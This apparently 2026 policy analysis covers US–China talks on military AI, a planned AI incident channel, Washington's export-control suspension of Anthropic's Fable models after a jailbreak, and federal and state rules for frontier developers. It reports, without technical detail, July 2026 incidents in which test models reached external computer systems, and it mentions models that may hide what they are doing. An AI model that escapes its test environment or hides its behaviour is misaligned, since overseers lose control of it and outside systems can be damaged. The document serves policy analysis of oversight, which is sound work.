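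Bessent described it in three ways during the interview, each with a different meaning. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). In the same sentence he said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover even one drone choosing a target, while the other two cover only major actions. The last concerns only how an operation begins, so a general could satisfy it by ordering an attack and then letting machines pick the targets.

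He did not define "major". A test based on the number of weapons could miss small actions with enormous consequences. If one Chinese drone sank one American ship near Taiwan, for example, it could start a war. Armed forces also want some weapons to run automatically, such as shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. A sensible definition would probably exempt those defences and include any attack likely to provoke retaliation, but the two militaries would have to write it down and agree on examples.

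"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because it covers both a person who presses a button when a screen turns green and one who studies the evidence for an hour and calls off the attack. The Reuters story refers to "other safeguards" besides human involvement but doesn't list any.

China has not confirmed Bessent's account in its published readouts. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". The remark is about AI in general, and Xinhua attributed it to Xi alone, as something the countries should do. The longer Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), has the same line. In that version, Trump mentions super intelligence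 once, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Neither readout contains a pledge about military decisions.

Xi's wording was not new either. He had told Trump at the White House in September that humanity should keep control of AI technology, according to CCTV News' *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments also agreed to a separate civilian dialogue during that visit. The November sentence therefore cannot indirectly confirm a new military agreement, since Xi had said much the same before there was one.

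Several explanations fit these facts. Xi may have agreed in private but preferred not to publish the agreement, Bessent may have described a polite exchange of general sentiments as something firmer, or the two sides may have understood the conversation differently. Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump, but he is not in the military chain of command, and he was describing a success of his own president's trip. Until Beijing confirms it, the Shenzhen understanding is best treated as an American account of a conversation. Both governments published the Lima statement, though it is brief and vague.

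More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A sentence about the understanding in both governments' readouts of that meeting would carry more weight than another interview.

American weapons policy is another place to look for results. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for a weapon that selects its own targets. In June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It orders an update to the directive, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The updated directive would be a natural place to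 define "major military action". If the Pentagon's rules never change to reflect what Bessent described, the understanding will have had little effect on the American side.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), however, interpreted the memorandum as a shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption. The memorandum replaced one that Biden had signed a few weeks before the Lima meeting. The framework accompanying Biden's memorandum forbade agencies to use AI to remove humans from critical nuclear decisions. The White House fact sheet on the new memorandum calls for "steerable, controllable" AI systems and clear accountability up to the president, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump may well have kept the old prohibition in some other form, but the change shows how easily a president can rewrite the domestic rules behind a predecessor's promise.

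### When the armed forces buy their models

Governments design nuclear weapons in their own laboratories but buy much of their AI. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their technology on its classified networks. A promise about military decisions might therefore depend on private developers.

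A dispute earlier that year tested this. Anthropic's terms excluded the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either excluded use, and that a supplier should not set limits for the military. When Anthropic refused in February to drop the exclusions, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

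Anthropic wanted more human control than its customer would write into a contract. The rest of this scenario involves the opposite problem, in which governments agree on limits and developers ignore them. Nine months later, Bessent described a limit on autonomous military action as a diplomatic achievement. Contract terms like Anthropic's would have made that limit easier to keep.

The government's response also shows how much power it has as a buyer. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on without prior approval. Fudan University, in Shanghai, cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that links this clause directly to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum also directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its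 policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The government cannot make a comparable threat against a developer that does not sell to it.

Open-weight models can give a government more control over the AI its military uses. NSPM-11 encourages the military to adapt open-source technology as well as commercial products. If the Pentagon runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the developer cannot switch it off or change it. The same lack of developer control makes these models difficult to regulate in private hands.

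A military that buys a model becomes dependent on the developer for information, because the developer usually knows more about the model than the customer does. An officer who is supposed to check a model's advice needs to know when it tends to be wrong and whether it behaves in use as it did during testing. A company that hid a serious flaw could leave a human formally in charge of a decision that the model had already distorted. The Pentagon can reduce this risk by testing models itself and by making disclosure a condition of purchase. It can do both as a customer, without regulating the rest of the AI industry.

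## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The military understanding that Bessent described concerns how armed forces use AI. In 2026 the two governments also began to discuss the models themselves, most of which belong to private companies. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The main results were a regular dialogue on AI and a plan for an incident channel, a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

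### What the governments announced

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. His remarks, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), covered both promoting and governing AI, but gave no date, agenda or participants for the dialogue. Bessent had a more specific aim and spoke of a "protocol", which Guo did not mention, to keep powerful AI models out of the hands of non-state actors, including terrorists and criminal gangs.

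The first session took place in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. CCTV News reported that Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said follow-up work would go through the same trade mechanism. That mechanism is an odd choice for talks about dangerous software, since neither man runs an agency that tests AI models, but it gives the dialogue two senior officials who already meet often. A breakdown in the trade talks could also disrupt the dialogue, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

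After the Washington summit, both governments published short, nearly identical passages on AI, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. Both provide for a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as already "established", with the next exchange to come "by November 2026". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has the two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue and hold the exchange "in November 2026". It lists AI seventh of the eight items.

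The governments also used different names for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (SI), but China's text uses "AI" throughout. Neither text defines an incident, so a literal reader could take an "SI incident" to involve only the most powerful systems and an "AI incident" to involve any system. The difference may not matter, since the Trump administration treats the terms as synonyms.

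The two presidents disagreed more about rules for AI than about whether to talk. In September Xi called for safeguards, while Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. They took much the same positions in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety. These positions were compatible, because the two countries could coordinate on safety without adopting global rules.

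BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and better-placed sources, including China's readout and Reuters' account of Bessent's interview the next day, do not mention guardrails. BigGo also reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed super intelligence without going into a specific definition. The guardrails are best treated as unconfirmed until one of the governments publishes something about them.

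### Did the November exchange take place?

Officials on both sides expected a proper session of the dialogue in November. In September, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) ("US and China to resume AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen") reported that Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. Bessent repeated this in a speech in New York on 10 November, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This went further than the September texts, which do not mention testing.

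On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less encouraging. When reporters asked whether the two countries had held serious discussions on AI guardrails since the September summit, he said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but "we don't have anything to announce on it" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the November exchange happened. Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting includes Xi's appeal for more communication on AI safety but does not mention a session of the dialogue. Bessent was in the city, but Reuters' report of his interview afterwards covers only the military understanding. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the exchange as scheduled for November in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Officials may well have met quietly alongside the summit, but neither government's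 account of Shenzhen identifies participants or gives a result.

A Chinese agenda for the session gives some idea of what a result would have looked like. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published it as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"). People on the Chinese negotiating side had told the account that the two countries had very little time in September, so they planned to take up specific issues in November. One was a shared way of grading risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. Another was which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if a government fails to report. The account also wanted China to participate fully in discussions about AI, and other countries to have more of a say.

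The two presidents agreed in September that there should be a channel and left their officials to work out what it was for. This order is normal in diplomacy, but it makes the missing November result more important than the limited publicity might suggest.

### How an alert would travel

An alert has to pass through a company and two governments before it can protect anyone, and at each step someone must already have the necessary duty or power.

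| Step | What it requires | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| A developer notices an incident | Monitoring of models during testing and use | Companies largely set their own practices |
| The developer tells its government | A duty to report, with a deadline | California and China have rules for some incidents, but no general US federal duty is known |
| An official judges the incident serious | A responsible agency and a threshold | No agency or threshold announced |
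| The official alerts the other government | A staffed line, and authority to share company information | An agreement to create the line |
| The other government acts | Power over companies and users at home | Only the powers that existing laws provide |

An AI model's developer may not be the one who notices an incident. A company that hosts its own model keeps records of what the model does, but an AI agent can take thousands of actions in a test before anyone reads those records. The owner of an affected computer system may see the damage sooner without realizing that an AI model caused it. If someone else is running an open-weight model, its developer may never find out about the incident.

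A company that does notice an incident may stay silent to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits or a delayed product launch. A legal duty to report would help. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report certain critical incidents to a state emergency office, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Since November 2025, China's cyberspace regulator has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Neither rule was designed for the incident channel, and California's emergency office is not a party to it. In EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said that each government should be able to warn the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of its models, and 15 days is far too slow for that.

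Next, an official has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell a rival about. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. International health rules show how governments can settle this in advance. Under those rules, a country asks whether an outbreak's impact is serious, whether the outbreak is unusual, whether it is likely to spread across borders, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. In a similar test for AI, officials might ask whether a model acted outside the limits its developer had set, whether it affected systems abroad, whether copies of it are still running, and whether other companies' models could do the same.

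A government may fail to report an incident even when the test for reporting is clear. China was bound by the International Health Regulations in December 2019, but the World Health Organization first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. Local officials and companies are often reluctant to send bad news upwards. An American official would have a further reason to hesitate, because an alert about a dangerous failure would also reveal to Beijing what an American model can do.

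Sending the alert raises a legal problem that public discussion has mostly missed. A useful warning would probably include details that a company considers confidential, such as how its model got out of a test. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information unless the law authorizes them to. The company could consent, or officials could send a vaguer warning. It would be better to settle this before an emergency.

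Someone also has to receive the alert. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would take his call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart, although the two defence ministries had a telephone line by then. Washington and Moscow have kept their hotline working since 1963 partly by exchanging test messages every hour. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes noted that neither Washington nor Beijing had made public who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

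The receiving government's options depend largely on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. The developer can shut down a hosted model, so the other country mostly needs to know what damage to look for. With an open-weight model, the receiving government could warn hospitals and banks, and it might order cloud companies to stop running the model, but copies on private machines would keep working. The September agreement gives neither government any new power to do these things.

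The channel could prevent a crisis even if this last step failed. If an American company's model escaped from a test and disrupted a Chinese power company, Beijing might assume that the US government had attacked it and retaliate. A quick message that it was an accident, with enough detail to check, could prevent that. Bessent seems to have had something similar in mind when he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Washington would need to know what happened, but neither government would need to control its developers. However, a government conducting a real attack would also say it was an accident, so the recipient would want evidence, which the company would often hold.

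### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that models they were testing had reached external computer systems. Officials in Washington and Beijing could read the disclosures when the public did. American officials may have learned of the incidents earlier if the companies told them privately. The timing matters because a government can give early warning of an incident only if it learns of the incident early.

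The incident channel could not have carried a warning in July because Trump and Xi did not agree to create it until September. The State Department could have sent a message through the Chinese embassy, but the two countries had not agreed that such an event warranted one.

Even if the channel had existed, it might not have been used. The companies had no general federal duty to report, so they would have decided whether and when to tell Washington. An official would then have had to classify an event that happened during a test. A threshold based on damage might have excluded it, while one based on loss of control would have included it. The latter seems closer to what the governments intended, since Sing Tao Daily reported that the hotline was meant to help them agree on major risks such as runaway AI agents. Near misses are also the most useful incidents to share because they reveal a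 weakness while there is still time to fix it elsewhere, which is why airlines report them.

Beijing's best response to an alert would have been to tell Chinese developers to check whether their own test systems were properly sealed off from the internet. Most developers would probably have done so willingly, since no company wants its model to break into a stranger's computers. Beijing's weak control over them would therefore have done little harm here.

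But the companies' public statements had already given Chinese developers much of the same warning. An alert between governments adds most when a company has published nothing, which is also when its government is least likely to know about the incident. A legal duty to report incidents would therefore improve the channel more than better equipment or more senior staff. The same is true in China, where a developer that kept an incident from the public might also keep it from the responsible ministry.

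### Keeping models away from non-state actors

The protocol that Bessent mentioned in May looks like an easier subject for agreement. A terrorist group with a model that could help it build a biological weapon would threaten both countries, and neither would fall behind in the AI race by stopping the group. Yet neither China's list of outcomes from September nor the AI passage in the White House fact sheet includes a protocol. Yuyuan Tantian also left it off its agenda for November. The two governments may have made the idea part of the dialogue or dropped it.

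It would be harder to carry out than the incident channel, because more people would have to change what they do. Taken literally, it would even exclude the developers, since private companies are non-state actors. Presumably Bessent meant malicious groups, but the two governments do not agree on which groups are malicious. In 2020, for example, the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists, but China still considers it a terrorist organization.

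Some parts of a protocol would be practical. Developers already want to protect their most valuable models from theft, and governments could help by telling them which hackers are trying to break in. Companies that provide hosted models could check who their customers are and close suspicious accounts. They see what customers ask for, which gives them at least some of the information they need, although a determined group can use false names or spread its requests over many accounts. If companies refused to check their customers, each government would need a law or a license condition to make them. Each government could also pass on tips about groups in the other's territory.

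None of this works for open-weight models, because anyone can download them, including the groups the protocol is meant to exclude. To keep the promise, the governments would have to stop developers from publishing models above some capability level. They could instead limit the protocol to hosted models and stolen weights, which would be more realistic but would leave out the models that terrorists can get most easily. American officials believe that part of the problem already exists. In the interview after Shenzhen, AsiaOne reported, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. In response, he wanted American labs to keep their technological lead, and he did not propose a joint rule with Beijing.

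### What the dialogue could achieve

Supporters of the dialogue mostly value it for making contact routine. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stable relations "more durable and institutionalized". His comments appear in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), which also reported that the September summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and which words the other side uses differently. This knowledge is valuable in an emergency, and the two governments can gain it without having any power over AI companies.

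American specialists were more cautious. After the May summit, DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, asked a group of experts what the visit had achieved. The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. By October, discussion had turned to how the dialogue might work in practice, the subject of a Brookings event that China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

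Bessent's proposed exchange on testing is probably the most useful item that the two governments could deliver by themselves. Officials and scientists could compare how they check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or hides what it is doing. If developers in both countries then used similar tests, each side could better understand the other's results. The two sides would limit what they share, because a detailed test for biological weapons knowledge may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass. Shared tests would also have no effect on developers that decline to run them.

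Abiri raised a related objection. He welcomed the September agreement as a good first step, but noted that an incident-reporting system starts working only after something has gone wrong. He thought the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. This would move the dialogue from communication between governments to rules for companies, where domestic control matters much more. Abiri saw an obstacle on the American side, an idea that he said had already become policy. Given Trump's comments on guardrails, he may be right about where the resistance lies, but China has called for safeguards without yet offering to require anything specific of its own developers in return.

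California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation could be slow at the federal level and that his state could try out arrangements and build trust in the meantime. This is somewhat plausible because several of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, the state already collects some incident reports, and it has signed non-binding climate agreements with China's national planning agency. But California could not represent the United States in a crisis, and the federal government might well object to a state sharing security information with Beijing.

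The more basic doubt is whether two rivals will tell each other anything embarrassing. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that analysts saw AI as a risk shared by both countries but expected competition to hinder cooperation. Rubio said in November that the Chinese system would always act in its own best interest. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms could rent in overseas data centres.

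Competing governments can still agree on an incident channel. In 1971, during their arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, because silence could have been fatal to both. But each government owned its nuclear weapons and could expect its officers to report an accident. Washington and Beijing would be promising to report AI incidents that they may learn about only if a company chooses to tell them.

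## What the US government can require of AI developers

No US federal law requires developers to test a frontier model before releasing it or gives an agency a general power to forbid the release. The government mostly asks companies to cooperate, above all through an executive order of June 2026. But ten days after President Trump signed it, his commerce secretary used an export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days. The government has more power over developers than its voluntary rules suggest, but much of it comes from laws Congress wrote for other purposes.

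### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign a broader order in May but called off the signing ceremony at the last minute. Several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), and Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), attributed the delay to concerns about American competitiveness. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

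The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although the governments at Bletchley worried about both dangers.

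Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for covered models. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the government may have access to a model more than a month before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company that offered access for only a weekend would still comply with the order. The order has no procedure for a model that does badly in the tests, and the company can release it even if officials object.

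Another clause provides that nothing in that section of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, secured the voluntary approach, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The clause only stops officials from using that section to create a licensing system. Elsewhere, the order preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

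One part of the order does involve compulsion: it tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The criminal laws against this apply to anyone, including a person running a modified open-weight model at home, but prosecutors have to identify that person first, usually after the damage is done.

### The framework nobody can read

The White House said in August that it had finished the framework for testing AI models on time, but refused to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. An official told Axios that just because the material was unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10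 September.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from people familiar with a White House meeting on 4 August. According to their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The last two criteria are not clearly defined. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. The government encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

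The limit on employees could be the most demanding part. As Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, it seems to restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model, which many earlier proposals overlooked. One of the OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July was unreleased at the time. However, a model submitted only when it is nearly finished may already have been in use inside the company for months.

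The framework reportedly excludes open models and explicitly places no restriction on them after release. This is a strange choice if the aim is to catch dangerous models early, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Nolan points out that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though their developers were unlikely to submit them to the NSA anyway. Some American companies that publish weights fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

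The benchmark may need to be secret to keep test questions from developers, but that doesn't explain why the rest of the framework is secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release it "baffling" in Forlini (2026), *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues for less regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" forming. Secrecy would also be a problem for any agreement with China, because Beijing could not tell whether American developers were following rules it had never seen.

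### How Washington took Fable offline

The US government barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it disabled both models for everyone. European newspapers and officials complained in June 2026 that Washington had cut Europe off from the Fable models. EU officials in Brussels had to negotiate with the White House over access to a private company's product, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found no sign of a deliberate move against Europe and says the order probably focused on foreigners because of the legal tool that happened to be available.

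The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

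Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the jailbreak exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and Anthropic reproduced the results with less capable models, including one of OpenAI's. The public evidence favors Anthropic's position, although the government may have known something it did not disclose.

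Lutnick's power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a license for sending sensitive technology abroad. The department normally does this through published rules, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Using one to control access to an AI model was new (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

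It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, examines this question. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable over the internet sees only its answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners in general.

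The government's best reply is that a model's answers can leak technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay finds the argument weak because the rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the original code from it. In January the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such use. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

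The Commerce Department lifted its block on Anthropic's Mythos in two stages. It first exempted a list of organizations and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. Mythos 5 initially returned only to American organizations, and Anthropic coordinated wider access with the government, according to MLex (2026).

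The African Futures and Innovation programme said Washington lifted the controls because it feared losing its lead over China. In his letter, Lutnick instead tied the decision to Anthropic's promises and reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke those promises. Both explanations may be partly right. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

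The episode is strong evidence that Washington has some power over AI developers. Within hours, it got Anthropic, a leading developer, to withdraw a product that, by the company's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. But the letter restricted only foreigners' access. A company that checked its customers' nationality in advance could have kept serving Americans, and the letter did not stop Anthropic from training a stronger model. The method also depends on the model being hosted, and export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

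### State laws, chips and contracts

The clearest American duties on frontier developers come from state laws. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, describe the risks of each new frontier model, and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed its own law in 2026. None of these laws requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

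These laws mostly require what leading companies already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compared several state bills and found that the more modest ones, which mirrored industry practice, became law while the strictest failed. The laws still have some value, because a company that abandons its own framework now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. In California that penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue can easily afford.

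Export controls on chips are much tougher, but they restrict Chinese firms. The Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November 2026, just before the Shenzhen summit. A small number of chip suppliers and data-centre operators have to comply, and they have valuable businesses to lose. An American developer at home can still buy as many chips as it can afford and train any model it likes. Washington therefore has a firmer legal hold on the computing power available to Chinese developers than on the conduct of American ones. This gives it something to trade in negotiations with Beijing but does not help it keep its own side of a bargain.

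The government can also threaten to end contracts, as NSPM-11 envisages, but Anthropic's experience suggests that this threat has limited force. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a few months after the Defense Department blacklisted it. A developer with many private customers can survive without federal contracts, but the threat would be far more serious for a smaller company that sells mainly to the military.

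### What a developer risks by declining

Suppose an American company finishes a hosted model that is exceptionally good at hacking and does not want the NSA to see it. The executive order does not authorize the government to fine the company for declining or to demand access. The company can release the model on schedule if it publishes whatever its state requires. The government may not know that the model crosses the classified threshold until it goes on sale, when officials could buy access like any other customer.

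Any trouble would come later. If officials found the model alarming, the commerce secretary could send another letter, and agencies could cancel contracts. The company would also lose its say in choosing trusted partners. The law firm Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework "coercive in practice" for this reason. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much government machinery it creates.

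Companies have behaved as though they agree. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers. In July Google gave officials early access to a model built for cybersecurity, and the companies at the August meeting accepted the framework. This doesn't prove that the threat worked, because companies have other reasons to cooperate. Testing with the government can reveal flaws before hackers find them, and a company can advertise that it took part.

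Cooperation also did not protect Anthropic. It had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before launch, and it already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department's AI center. If a company that cooperates can still receive a letter, the threat of one gives companies less reason to submit their next model. It may only encourage them to stay on good terms with the administration. The threat is therefore a poor basis for carrying out an international agreement, because a company could win favour in ways unrelated to safety.

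An American developer of open-weight models faces even less pressure, since the framework reportedly does not apply to it. The Commerce Department might try to stop a dangerous release if it heard about the plan in time. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, so the government would have a stronger legal case than it had with Fable's hosted service. It would still have to overcome the exemption for published software, and probably a claim that publishing weights is protected speech, before the developer uploaded the weights.

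### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress tried in the summer and autumn of 2026 to replace these improvised powers with proper ones. Four proposals attracted the most attention.

| Proposal | What it would add | Stage before the November elections |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | National duties for frontier developers, with a three-year override of state laws on AI development | Discussion draft |
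| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and temporary emergency orders | Bipartisan House bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to slow, restrict or shut down a model | Bipartisan House bill |
| Senate draft | A duty to guard against catastrophic risks, and a power to block releases | Stalled talks, no published text |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first as a draft in June. The draft also covers worker training and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI, but not how companies develop it. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft.

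Trahan then co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, the most carefully designed of the four. Her office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose critical safety incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. The largest would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their risks continuously and give it access to unredacted records. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

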